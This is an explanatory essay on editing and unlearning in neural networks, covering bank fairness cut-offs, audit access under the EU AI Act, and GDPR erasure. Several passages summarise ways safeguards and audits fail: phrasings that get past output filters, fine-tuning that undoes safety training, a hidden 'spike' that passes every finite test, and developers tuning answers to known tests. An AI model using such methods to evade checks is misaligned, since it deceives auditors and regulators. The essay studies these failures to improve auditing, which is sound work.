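Without any of this access, the bank can still set a separate cut-off for each group. Suppose it approves anyone with a repayment score of at least 0.60. In group A, 80 of 100 creditworthy applicants and 20 of 100 future defaulters reach that score, compared with 60 and 10 in group B. If another 20 creditworthy applicants and 14 future defaulters in group B score between 0.52 and 0.60, lowering that group's cut-off to 0.52 raises its approval rates to 80% and 24%. The equalised odds difference falls from 0.20 to 0.04.

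A single cut-off can rarely match both rates exactly, so Hardt, Price and Srebro's method sometimes picks between two cut-offs at random within a group. Two identical applicants can therefore get different answers.

The network still produces the same scores. If the bank also uses those scores to set interest rates, creditworthy applicants in group B will continue to pay higher rates because of the old errors.

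Someone without access to a language model's weights can still filter its output with a separate program that blocks certain answers, or begin every conversation with an instruction such as "do not discuss this person". Batorski and colleagues describe such measures as deflecting the information rather than removing it. A user may find a phrasing that gets past the filter or instruction, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without either.

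Some providers let customers fine-tune a model through an interface. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives OpenAI's interface for GPT-3.5 as an example. The customer supplies training examples, and the provider's computers run the gradient steps. This changes the weights, but normally only in the customer's version, so the provider's original stays the same. The customer can't restrict the change to one layer or inspect the changed weights. Fine-tuning may also hide an ability without removing it. The paper cites several studies in which a small amount of further fine-tuning almost entirely undid a language model's safety training.

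### Are questions and answers enough for an audit?

Casper and colleagues' main argument is about judging models rather than changing them. They contrast black-box access, where an auditor sends inputs and sees outputs, with white-box access to weights, internal activity and gradients. Grey-box access is between the two and gives the auditor some internal information, such as the probability of each token. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

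One argument against relying on black-box access is that an auditor can't try every possible input, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. An auditor with only black-box access also can't examine the parts of a system separately, and so may be unable to tell whether a vendor edited its network or put a filter in front of it.

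With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients to calculate which change to an input is most likely to cause a failure. At the time, researchers had designed several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 this way on open models, then tried them on the closed ones. Looking inside can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier can't predict from the chatbot's internal activity whether a user said they were liberal or conservative, the chatbot is unlikely to adapt its answers to the user's stated politics. An auditor could test the bank's network for traces of gender in the same way.

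The paper is a survey, and its evidence is uneven. Gradient attacks dominate for image models, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box attacks on language models are competitive and that tools for interpreting internal activity remain imperfect. They also quote Google, which told EU legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and they call this claim unsubstantiated.

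*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a stronger case for black-box tests. It treats them as the minimum for any informative audit because they work on every kind of model, show how the system would behave in practice and carry less risk than deeper access. It leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box tests. Black-box access can be enough to show that a weight edit failed, since that takes only one bad answer, but showing that the edit succeeded on every input is much harder.

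Later work mostly refines Casper and colleagues' position. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that deeper access reduces both false alarms and missed dangers, and that the time evaluators are given also matters. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, with white-box access for cases such as a sharp rise in capability or a release decision that depends on the evaluation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access is still often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion.

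Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access is necessary but not sufficient, because developers also decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing. The same is true of an edit, because the new weights don't record how the operator chose λ or which examples it left out of the retain set. Casper and colleagues' outside-the-box access would help, since it can include the weights from before and after a fix. Subtracting one set from the other shows exactly which layers changed and by how much.

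### An edit that passes every test

*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) formalises the complaint about untested inputs by proving that no finite, deterministic black-box test can certify that an edit has removed a behaviour.

The networks studied have one output for each skill. A network has skill A if output A is above zero for every input in a certain region. An edit removes the skill if it makes that output zero or below throughout that region. The main edit studied, ablation, sets the incoming weights and constants of the neurons that compute the skill to zero.

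The proof hides a narrow spike between the test points. Three other neurons, which the edit leaves alone, compute

t(x) = β[σ(x − c + w) − 2σ(x − c) + σ(x − c − w)]

The function t(x) is zero until x reaches c − w, rises to βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w and stays there. After the edit, output A is t(x) − βw/2, which is positive only within w/2 of c.

Suppose the tester tries x = 0.700 and x = 0.702, and the spike has c = 0.701, w = 0.0006 and β = 1,000. The output is −0.3 at both test points, so the skill seems to be gone. But the output is 0.3 halfway between them, and it is above zero from 0.7007 to 0.7013.

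Uddin and colleagues built such a network with two inputs. Tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs found no trace of the skill, but it remained in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart. The edit provably preserved a second skill, as intended, so a tester who checked both skills would still have approved the edit.

The example is less surprising than the size of the grid suggests. The grid has 201 rows and 201 columns, but the spike depends on only one of the two inputs, so the grid tests just 201 values of that input. The band fills about 0.15% of the region. The 300 random inputs had a 64% chance of missing it, while 2,000 would have had about a 5% chance. However, the construction works for a band of any width, so no fixed number of tests is enough for every network.

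Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help if the tester follows fixed rules. Suppose the tester approves a network from which an edit really has removed the skill. Adding a spike that avoids every input tried would leave the answers to those tests unchanged, so the tester would choose the same inputs again and reach the same verdict. Any tester who approves a good edit this way must therefore also approve a bad one.

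Formal analysis of the weights does find the remaining violation. Uddin and colleagues convert every weight to an exact fraction and treat each neuron as two cases, on and off. A program called a solver then searches the region for an input that gives an output above zero. It either returns one, as it did here, or proves that none exists.

Ordinary training can also produce such failures. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, Uddin and colleagues found three where an edit passed tests on a full grid of inputs and 1,000 random inputs, as well as the checks on the other skill, but the solver found that the network still had the skill it was meant to remove. None of two million random inputs landed in the regions where that skill remained, so those regions make up less than about 1.5 millionths of the domain. The researchers found no such case among 160 networks with two or three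 inputs.

The solver can also prove that an edit worked. On a very small transformer, it certified for every possible input sequence that the edit had removed one skill and kept another, even when small disturbances altered the numbers that represent each token. The edit did weaken the kept skill, reducing the disturbance it could withstand from 0.034 to 0.013. For a larger transformer, with two layers and 64 numbers per token, Uddin and colleagues used a method that passes ranges through the network, as PREPARED does. This method proved that the skill stayed removed for disturbances up to 0.0091, and the smallest disturbance with which an attack brought it back was 0.03, so the actual limit lies between those values.

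Ablation left the preserved skill untouched in networks where separate neurons computed the two skills, whereas adding a steering vector to the neurons' constants weakened that skill steadily as the dose rose. A larger dose also doesn't always remove more of the targeted skill. In one constructed network, doses from 0.5 to 1.5 remove the targeted skill, doses between 1.5 and 2.5 bring it back, and doses from 2.5 upwards remove it again.

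These results have narrow limits:

- **Size:** With 12 numbers per token and disturbances included, the exact solver already ran out of time. Even the larger transformer is tiny beside a commercial language model, and replacing a single token moves its input about 324 times as far as the certified disturbance.
- **Specification:** The skills have exact definitions, such as whether the input contains more opening than closing quotation marks. No such definition exists for "gives dangerous advice".
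- **Randomised testers:** The theorem doesn't cover a tester who chooses inputs at random and adapts along the way. Such a tester can support a claim about probability, which is often what an auditor wants.

The theorem also allows the network to be as steep as the spike requires. If a tester knew that the output could never change by more than 300 per unit of x, the two readings of −0.3 would show that the output doesn't rise above zero between them. But to confirm such a limit, the tester would need either access to the weights or trust in the developer.

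### Who holds the access?

| Who | What they can usually inspect | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything | Every copy it runs |
| Business customer of a hosted model | Outputs, sometimes token probabilities | Cut-offs, filters, instructions and its own fine-tuned version |
| Outside auditor | Mostly outputs, on the developer's terms | Nothing |
| EU AI Office (general-purpose models only) | Whatever an access decision specifies, which can include the weights | Nothing directly |
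| User of open weights | All the weights | Their own copy |

Users of open weights can apply every method in this field, but only to their own copies. A developer that has to erase someone's data from a published model can release an edited version but can't recall the files people have already downloaded.

The European Commission's AI Office has the strongest powers of any outsider here. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act allows the Office to evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate systemic risks. To do so, the Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code.

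The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows an access decision to cover the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with it. The decision can extend to every level of access that the provider's employees have. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines under the Act can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

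The known uses of these new enforcement powers have so far been milder. The Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It is also considering longer inspections. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (27 November 2026) invites experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The workshop will discuss what evaluators should see and may publish. A business that builds on someone else's model has no comparable right to inspect it, but it can complain to the Commission if it believes the provider has broken the rules, as the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026)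 explains.

None of this covers the bank's network, which predicts defaults and isn't a general-purpose model. If it counts as high-risk, the national financial supervisor would normally oversee it under the European Commission's text of *Article 74*. Once the Act's rules for such systems apply, the supervisor will get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data. It can see source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and if tests based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. These provisions don't mention weights, so a supervisor who wanted them might first have to argue that they count as documentation or source code.

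### Examining weights without taking a copy

A developer can give auditors access to the weights without handing over the file. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's computers but can't download the weights. In one version, the auditor writes a test using a mock model and mock data, then submits it for the developer to run on the real ones. An auditor could propose an edit the same way, by submitting a program that calculates P and receiving only the edited model's test results.

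Such an interface has to limit what it returns as well as hide the weights. Casper and colleagues warn that sharing a layer's inputs multiplied by its weights may let someone reconstruct the weights. If X holds n independent input vectors to a layer with n inputs, and Y holds the matching outputs before any constant is added or σ is applied, then W = YX⁻¹. For a 768-input layer in BERT, 768 such pairs would be enough.

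Auditors who need more freedom can work in a secure room at the developer's site. The International Atomic Energy Agency already employs more than 300 nuclear inspectors who work on site. Charnock and colleagues also discuss secure enclaves (protected computing environments) and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the model. Both probably need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them at scale, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

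### Secrets, theft and reversal

Developers have good reasons for caution, because evaluators might leak a model's design or carry know-how from one company to another, as Charnock and colleagues point out. An evaluator who can fine-tune a model may also learn how to get around its safeguards. The usual remedies are confidentiality agreements, limited accounts and access logs. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own staff may pose a greater risk, since rival companies regularly try to recruit them. The EU regulation requires experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols. Their independence depends partly on their business ties over the previous 12 months.

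The regulation also lets the Commission make a provider switch off logging of the Commission's access where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. This stops the provider from watching the tests and preparing for them, but it also removes a record that could help trace a theft. I expect providers to resist this provision more than most.

Another objection is that anyone who can edit a model can also reverse an edit. This is true, because subtracting P from the edited matrix restores W exactly. Someone without P can restore an old copy of the file or fine-tune the model to bring the behaviour back. The objection has no good answer for open weights, since people already have copies of the original.

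For a hosted model, the objection mostly concerns people who can write to the deployed copy, and auditors don't need that access. They can try to reverse the edit on an isolated copy, which is a useful test of whether the edit removed anything. The developer is best placed to undo an edit in practice, because it can reinstall the old weights after the audit, and restricting auditors' access doesn't prevent that.

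### Permission to inspect and authority to change

A regulator with access to every weight still can't install an edit itself. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that a provider take measures to comply, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to reduce such a risk, the Commission can make them binding. The power to modify a system's state during an evaluation applies only to the test, not to the version that customers use.

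It seems sensible for the developer, rather than the auditor, to make weight edits. An edit that narrows an error gap may damage other behaviour, and the developer has the data and staff to check for this. An auditor who made the edit would also be judging their own work. But the developer may then use a filter instead of the edit the auditor had in mind, and an auditor with only black-box access may be unable to tell which one the developer used.

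## How can anyone check that the edit worked, and does it last?

Subtracting the old weights from the new ones shows an auditor what changed, but not whether the unwanted information is gone. The network may still contain it even if it no longer produces it in reply to the usual questions. An operator who only wants a chatbot to avoid a subject might accept that, but a borrower who asked their bank to erase their data would have good reason to object.

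### Removed information and suppressed answers

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and scores the right one 3 higher than the wrong one, which gives the right one a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 95%. An edit to the last layer that subtracts 10 from the right answer's score cuts that probability to 0.1%. But the earlier layers still compute the answer, and adding 10 back restores the original probability. A different edit could change the earlier layers so that they no longer compute the answer. A test that records only the model's final choice would give the same result for both edits.

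Scoring rules can make a model seem to have forgotten a subject when it has only stopped replying with a single letter. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025) found that answer formats explain the low accuracy of some unlearned models. The researchers scored any answer in the wrong format at 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

Shone and Dunlap, of the AI company Anthropic, examined public language models that other researchers had trained to forget computer-security knowledge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The figures here come from a Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The researchers compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible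 answers, rather than asking it to choose a letter. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer was still the most probable for most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning. In a few models, returning a few dozen of some 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some suppressed answers the most probable again.

Some methods suppressed the answer in the last layers, much like the subtraction above. With others, text about computer security triggered activity that disrupted the rest of the calculation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test were in this second group. GROM's edit for hazardous biology also scrambles a layer's output, so we can't tell from its 29% score on that benchmark whether the knowledge is gone.

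### What strategic questions recovered

On 30 November 2026 Microsoft Research published a blog post, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Hughes, 2026), about a controlled study of the same problem. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), which lists the same eight researchers as the post, gives the study's design and results.

Researchers trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on TOFU's 200 invented authors, then used four fine-tuning methods to make it forget two of them. A second language model turned the 40 questions about those two authors into eight kinds of strategic question and revised the ones that failed. A third model scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.2 counted as a leak. Forget quality, the standard measure, compares how the model answers plain questions with how a model that never learned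 about those authors answers them. The best score is 1.

| Method | Forget quality | Replies that leaked |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The treated model therefore had a nearly perfect forget quality but a leak rate only 13 points below the untreated model's. It leaked 2.95% of the time when asked plain questions in seven other languages. However, Gupta and colleagues scored those answers by word overlap, which may miss a correct answer in another script.

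The leak rates probably overstate how much the models retained. When a person checked ten replies, they disagreed with the automatic verdict on three. Two were plausible but wrong answers that had counted as leaks, and one was a real leak that the scoring missed. Some answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the SimNPO model correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti. Gupta and colleagues compare their leak rates with those of the model before unlearning, but a model that had never learned about the two authors would also sometimes leak by this measure, and its rate would show how much of the 75% is guesswork.

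### The retrained model as a yardstick

A model trained on everything except the forget set is the best reference because it shows what someone could still infer or guess without the data. The bank could retrain its small network ten times without the borrower's record and check whether the edited network's predictions fall within the range of the ten retrained networks' predictions. It needs several retrained networks because randomness in training makes each one slightly different.

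In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) made the comparison practical for language models by using small ones, with about 0.4 to 1.7 billion weights. They taught each model two sets of invented facts, then used several methods to remove one set. They also trained a reference model on the same material without that set. They repeated this for 45 combinations of model and random seed, producing 820 unlearned models.

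Many of these matched the reference on the wordings used in training, which is the usual check. On new wordings, the models that passed still gave the forgotten facts far too high a probability, on average 2.82 natural-log units above the never-learned level, or about 17 times as high. By comparison, two retrainings of the reference differed by less than 0.93 units for nine facts in ten.

Between 77% and 87% of the models from methods that minimise a loss, such as gradient ascent and NPO, clearly retained the facts they were meant to forget when tested with other wordings. With methods that act on the weights directly, including task-vector subtraction, the forgetting carried over to new wordings. This is encouraging for direct edits as a way to remove information, but these methods also damaged the facts the model was supposed to keep.

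### What a checker can conclude without one

Yang and Yeung's substitute for a retrained model needs a copy of the model from before it learned the facts, along with similar facts that it never learned. For each fact, the checker calculates

Δ = (loss in the edited model) − (loss in the earlier copy)

where the loss is higher when the model finds the fact less probable. Suppose a never-learned fact goes from 6.0 to 6.3, because the edit slightly damaged the model, and a supposedly forgotten one goes from 6.0 to 3.5. The changes are 0.3 and −2.5, so the model still holds something about the second fact. Using the change rather than the loss itself keeps general damage from passing as forgetting, since damage raises both.

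The checker then tests whether the forgotten facts rank below the never-learned ones more often than expected by chance. With four facts of each kind, there are 70 ways to arrange the two groups, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. A checker comparing 20 edited models at the 5% level needs a p-value of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 or less for each model, so no model could fail, however much it remembered. With four forgotten facts and 16 never-learned ones, there are 4,845 arrangements, and the smallest possible p-value drops to about 0.0002, which is low enough. Adding these facts takes almost no work, because the checker only has to run them through the model.

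The larger test rejected 498 of the 820 models. In a separate trial, it rejected the model with no unlearning in all 45 cases and accepted the retrained one in 44. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because only 28% of the models that passed were statistically equivalent to one that had never learned the facts. A model changed only by subtracting 10 from the scores of the forgotten answers, as in the example above, still passed every test in 12 of 45 cases. This agrees with the proof that no fixed set of black-box tests can certify a removal. Without a retrained model, a checker can show that an edit failed or report finding no trace of the information, but can't certify that it is gone.

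Yang and Yeung also tried a stricter certificate with fixed limits on damage. Even the retrained model qualified for it in only 1 of 45 cases, so the limits were wrong.

### Rounding the weights

Even a successful edit can disappear during routine maintenance, such as rounding the weights to fewer bits. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, explain how this can cancel an edit. Rounding to N bits replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step

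s = (largest weight, ignoring its sign) / 2ᴺ⁻¹

If the largest weight is 0.8, the rounding step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits. Suppose an edit changes a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the change is lost. At 8 bits, they round to about 0.319 and 0.338, so the change survives.

Small changes can still survive 4-bit rounding on average. If the weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, raising them all by a fifth of a rounding step pushes about a fifth of them over a boundary, and each of those moves by a whole step. *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (2026) argues that this normally protects small edits, and traces the failures to a defect in common unlearning software. Two public codebases store the weights in a coarse 16-bit format during training. Any update smaller than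 half the gap between two neighboring storable values is lost to rounding, which froze 83% to 95% of the weights. A closed-form edit makes its whole change at once, so it should be less affected, and GROM's edits did hold at 4 bits.

The measured effects of rounding the weights vary widely. In Abitante and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, forgotten text hardly returned at 4 bits. Word-for-word copying of the Harry Potter novels stayed at 0 with one method and fell from 54.6 to 41.2 with another. The first method's score on knowledge the model should keep fell from 68.7 to 53.8, but the unedited model's score fell by a similar amount. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding raised the score for knowledge of forgotten news articles from 19.4 to 28.8 but lowered it for the novels from 30.9 to 25.5. *KUDA* (2026) reports no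 consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), the model's accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 24.4% to 25.4% at 8 bits, which is still about chance.

A checker should test the exact rounded file that will go into use. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) suggests a quick first check: counting the share of edited weights whose rounded value differs from the original's. A share near zero means rounding has practically restored the old model. A high share shows only that the edit survived rounding, and the edit may not have worked in the first place.

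### Further training

Fine-tuning an edited model can also weaken the edit. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that language models kept about 80% of the facts from their original training through several kinds of fine-tuning, but retained edited facts less well. Edits made with ROME and MEMIT were among the least durable. According to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025), the loss is generally worse in smaller models and when fine-tuning changes all the weights. Sometimes the fine-tuned model gives neither the original answer nor the edited one. Fine-tuning can remove an edit even when it changes only the unedited layers.

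The concern with unlearning is that old content comes back. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then asked about others that can't be deduced from the first group. Accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even after fine-tuning on harmless text that contains none of it.

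*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) offers an explanation for why later training can undo an edit, based on networks that compute logical clauses. After the researchers erased one clause, training on unrelated clauses moved the weights almost straight back towards their original values. This may happen because the rest of the network is still adapted to those values, so ordinary training tends to restore them.

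A fair test gives the edited model and a retrained model the same further training, because any model can learn or guess something from new data. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) does this for models of knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things. If the edited model regains 60 of 100 facts and the retrained model gets 10, the difference of 50 is evidence that the edit left information behind.

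These experiments concern facts and unlearning, but the bank's fairness edit carries a similar risk. If the bank updates its network every month on new loan records with the ordinary loss, the error gap may reopen because that loss doesn't penalize it. To keep the gap closed, the bank would have to add it to the loss or repeat the edit after each update.

### When "I don't know" is the wrong description

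Asking an edited model what it has forgotten isn't a reliable check either. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) tested nine unlearning methods for honesty, which they define by a model's replies, without implying intent. None fully met their standard, which requires a model to say that it lacks the removed knowledge, keep saying so when asked again, and remain accurate about everything else.

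The models failed in different ways. Asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, a model edited with RMU invented a description, while one edited with NPO repeated meaningless tokens. A third method, which trains the model to refuse, produced many refusals, but multiple-choice tests showed that much of the knowledge remained.

Gu and colleagues asked a mild follow-up question to find such superficial refusals. If a model refuses 80 of 100 questions and refuses 40 of those again, its refusal rate after two rounds is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. They also added "I don't know" as an extra multiple-choice option, then replaced it with an irrelevant sentence about the weather. Models edited by gradient ascent often chose the extra option in both cases. When the researchers shuffled the positions of the options, the models chose the extra one at a rate closer to chance, so they had mostly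 been favouring a position on the list.

This standard sometimes conflicts with the retraining standard. A model that never learned about a borrower might invent an answer, so the retraining standard allows an edited model to do the same. An honest refusal is better for the person asking. But if the model refuses questions about one borrower and answers questions about people it never learned about, the refusal suggests that this borrower once asked for erasure.

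### What an editor can hand to a checker

The simplest evidence is a record of which matrices changed, the settings, the forget and retain sets, and a cryptographic hash of the model file before and after the edit. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file does, so a checker can use it to confirm that the file in use is the one that passed the tests.

A checker can verify the calculation behind a closed-form edit without repeating it. GROM's edit P must satisfy PA = (w_f/s) D X_fᵀ. In the two-weight example with the retain input (0, 1), P is (−0.990, 0) and A has 1.01 on its diagonal, so PA is (−1, 0), which matches the right-hand side. For large matrices, the checker can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. If the sides differ, each random list gives different results at least half the time, so 20 lists leave less than one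 chance in a million of missing the error (apart from rounding errors). Fine-tuning has no such shortcut, because its result depends on thousands of steps in order.

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle establish the same equation. It should take much less computation for a single-step edit than for a training run, because the calculation being proved is much shorter. Either way, the checker learns only that the editor applied the formula to the stated data, not whether the formula removed the information.

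An editor can also report the influence of each deleted example, either as its share of GROM's edit or as the size of its Newton step. The size of the Newton step is closer to what a borrower wants to know, but it is reliable only for simple models or the last layer of a network.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose statistical evidence for language models. The provider runs each text through the old and new models and calculates

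G = average over tokens of [ln p_old − ln p_new]

A token whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05 adds 2.3 to the average, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.49 adds 0.02. An unlearning method is auditable if G is reliably larger for the deleted texts than for the retained ones. Tiwary and colleagues tested eleven methods on four criteria: auditability, forgetting, preserving other knowledge, and whether outsiders could tell what had been deleted. No method met all four, four methods met three, and eight met the auditability criterion.

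The remedy has two stages. The first trains the unlearned model until G for the deleted texts reaches at least 6, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. The second uses the original model to draft every reply and rejects drafts with a high G. This improved the average scores on all four criteria.

However, this is weak evidence of erasure. A large G shows that the new model gives the deleted text less probability, but subtracting 10 from the scores of the right answers would achieve that too. The audit number is even less informative when a model is trained directly on it. The second stage also keeps running the original model, which still has the deleted data in its weights, behind what amounts to a filter. This may be a good safeguard for a chatbot, but a borrower's data would still be in the system.

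### Tests before release and after each update

| Test | Compare with | Warning sign | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the file in use | The editor's record | Any difference | Every installation |
| Reworded and strategic questions, marked on the whole answer | A retrained model, or else the model before the edit | More correct answers than the retrained model gives | Every change to the weights |
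| Probability of the erased facts in new wordings | Similar facts that the model never learned | Erased facts are still more probable | Every change to the weights |
| Follow-up questions after a refusal | The first reply | The refusal gives way to an answer | Every fine-tuning run |
| Adjacent subjects, a general exam and some free writing | The original model | Losses above an agreed limit | Every change to the weights |
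| The rounded version | The unrounded version | Erased content returns while other scores don't rise | Every new format |
| Brief, harmless training on an isolated copy | A retrained model with the same training | Erased content returns faster | Every new edit |
| Error gaps, from actual decisions | The agreed limit | A gap above the limit | Every update, and whenever the mix of applicants changes |

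*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which covers models that handle both images and text, includes several of these tests. It also includes a test in which a linear classifier is trained to predict the erased information from the model's internal activity. If the classifier does better than a control, the information is still in the model, even if no question brings it out.

The checker should also run the same tests on the unedited model, and on a retrained model if there is one. The unedited model should fail and the retrained one should pass. If either result is different, the tests need correcting before anyone uses them to judge the edit.

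To repeat the erasure tests in a year's time and check whether the model still holds a borrower's details, someone has to keep those details, or at least questions and answers based on them. An independent checker could hold them under seal so that the bank can delete its copy, but the borrower would have to agree to another organisation keeping their data.

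## Does an edited model satisfy the law?

The borrower who asked the bank to erase their data may have a legal right to erasure, but no regulator appears to have said that editing the weights is enough. Whether an edit satisfies the law depends on which law applies. The main question under data protection and copyright law is what the weights still contain. Under discrimination law, it is how the bank treats applicants, and under product rules, whether the edited network still counts as the system that passed its assessment.

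### When a model contains personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to erasure of their personal data in certain cases, such as when they withdraw consent or the organisation holding the data no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, so a bank can probably keep the file of someone who is still repaying a loan. The right applies to a trained network only if the network itself contains personal data.

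The main guidance on this question is *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Board accepts that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even if the model wasn't designed to reveal it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that anyone could extract their data directly from the model or obtain it by asking the model questions. The assessment has to consider every means that the organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

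This test is hard for an edit to pass. Removing one borrower doesn't make the network anonymous, because the test also covers everyone else in the training data. An edit that only blocks an answer in the last layer may fail even for that borrower, since the EDPB expects authorities to consider direct access to the model as well as queries. The EDPB allows for different conclusions about a public model and one that only employees can use, so the bank's small internal network has a better chance of passing than a language model with open weights.

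The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) tie the answer more explicitly to who holds the data. If the bank gives its edited network to an independent research institute, the network could be anonymous for the institute but not for the bank, which still has the loan files. A cloud company that runs the network on the bank's behalf has to judge anonymity from the bank's perspective. The guidelines are a draft that was open for comment until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). They say that they don't interpret legal duties to erase the original data.

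Those duties can reach the bank's backups. If the bank keeps the old weights so it can reverse the edit, it still has whatever they contain about the borrower. Keeping the edit P has the same effect, because the bank could subtract P from the new weights to recover the old ones. The bank can safely keep a hash of the old file.

### Is suppressing an answer erasure?

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), comes closest to answering whether an edited model satisfies the law. Developers told it that retraining was impractical and that they should handle erasure with output filters. The ICO replied in *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* that filters may not be sufficient because they don't remove the data from the model, and that people's rights cover the trained model if it contains personal data. The same reasoning should apply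 to an edit that leaves the information in the weights and only stops the model from stating it. The ICO also received many arguments about unlearning, but they mostly concerned theory rather than current practice.

The French regulator, CNIL, is more accommodating. Its *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* recommends retraining unless the burden on the organisation is disproportionate, which depends mainly on how sensitive the data are and what harm their disclosure could do. The organisation can collect several requests and retrain once, but it normally has one month to respond, with up to two more for complex cases. PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR* reports that if retraining is disproportionate, the organisation must use robust filters or other measures on the outputs. CNIL prefers general rules against producing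 personal data to a blacklist of names.

An edit that removes at least some of the information seems better than a filter, so it would be odd for CNIL to accept the filter and reject the edit. CNIL mentions that influence functions, which are closely related to the Newton step, might one day make it possible to identify and correct the weights affected by outliers in the data. For now, it says, an organisation generally can't tell which weights correspond to a particular person. A Newton step doesn't require this, because it uses the person's record to calculate a change to all the weights. But it does need the record, so an organisation that has deleted its training data may have to ask the borrower for the details again.

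Legal scholars disagree about whether people can insist on retraining. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes one view that they can, because only full retraining comes with a proven guarantee, and contrasts it with CNIL's view that very high costs can justify a refusal. The disagreement hardly matters for the bank, which can retrain in about an hour and should do so. The developer of a large language model can reasonably argue that retraining costs too much, but that argument doesn't apply to an edit that takes two minutes. Such edits may therefore make it harder to refuse erasure requests altogether.

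The developer could still object that the edit would damage the model. Grasshoff and colleagues consider it unclear how much damage would justify a refusal. They also point out that researchers have reconstructed deleted data by querying a model before and after unlearning and comparing the answers. Releasing an edited model alongside the original could therefore expose the person who asked for the deletion.

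The GDPR also requires an organisation that erases data to tell the data's recipients, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But companies in a chain of models usually know only their immediate neighbours, according to Grasshoff and colleagues, so the developer of a widely copied model may not know who needs the edited version.

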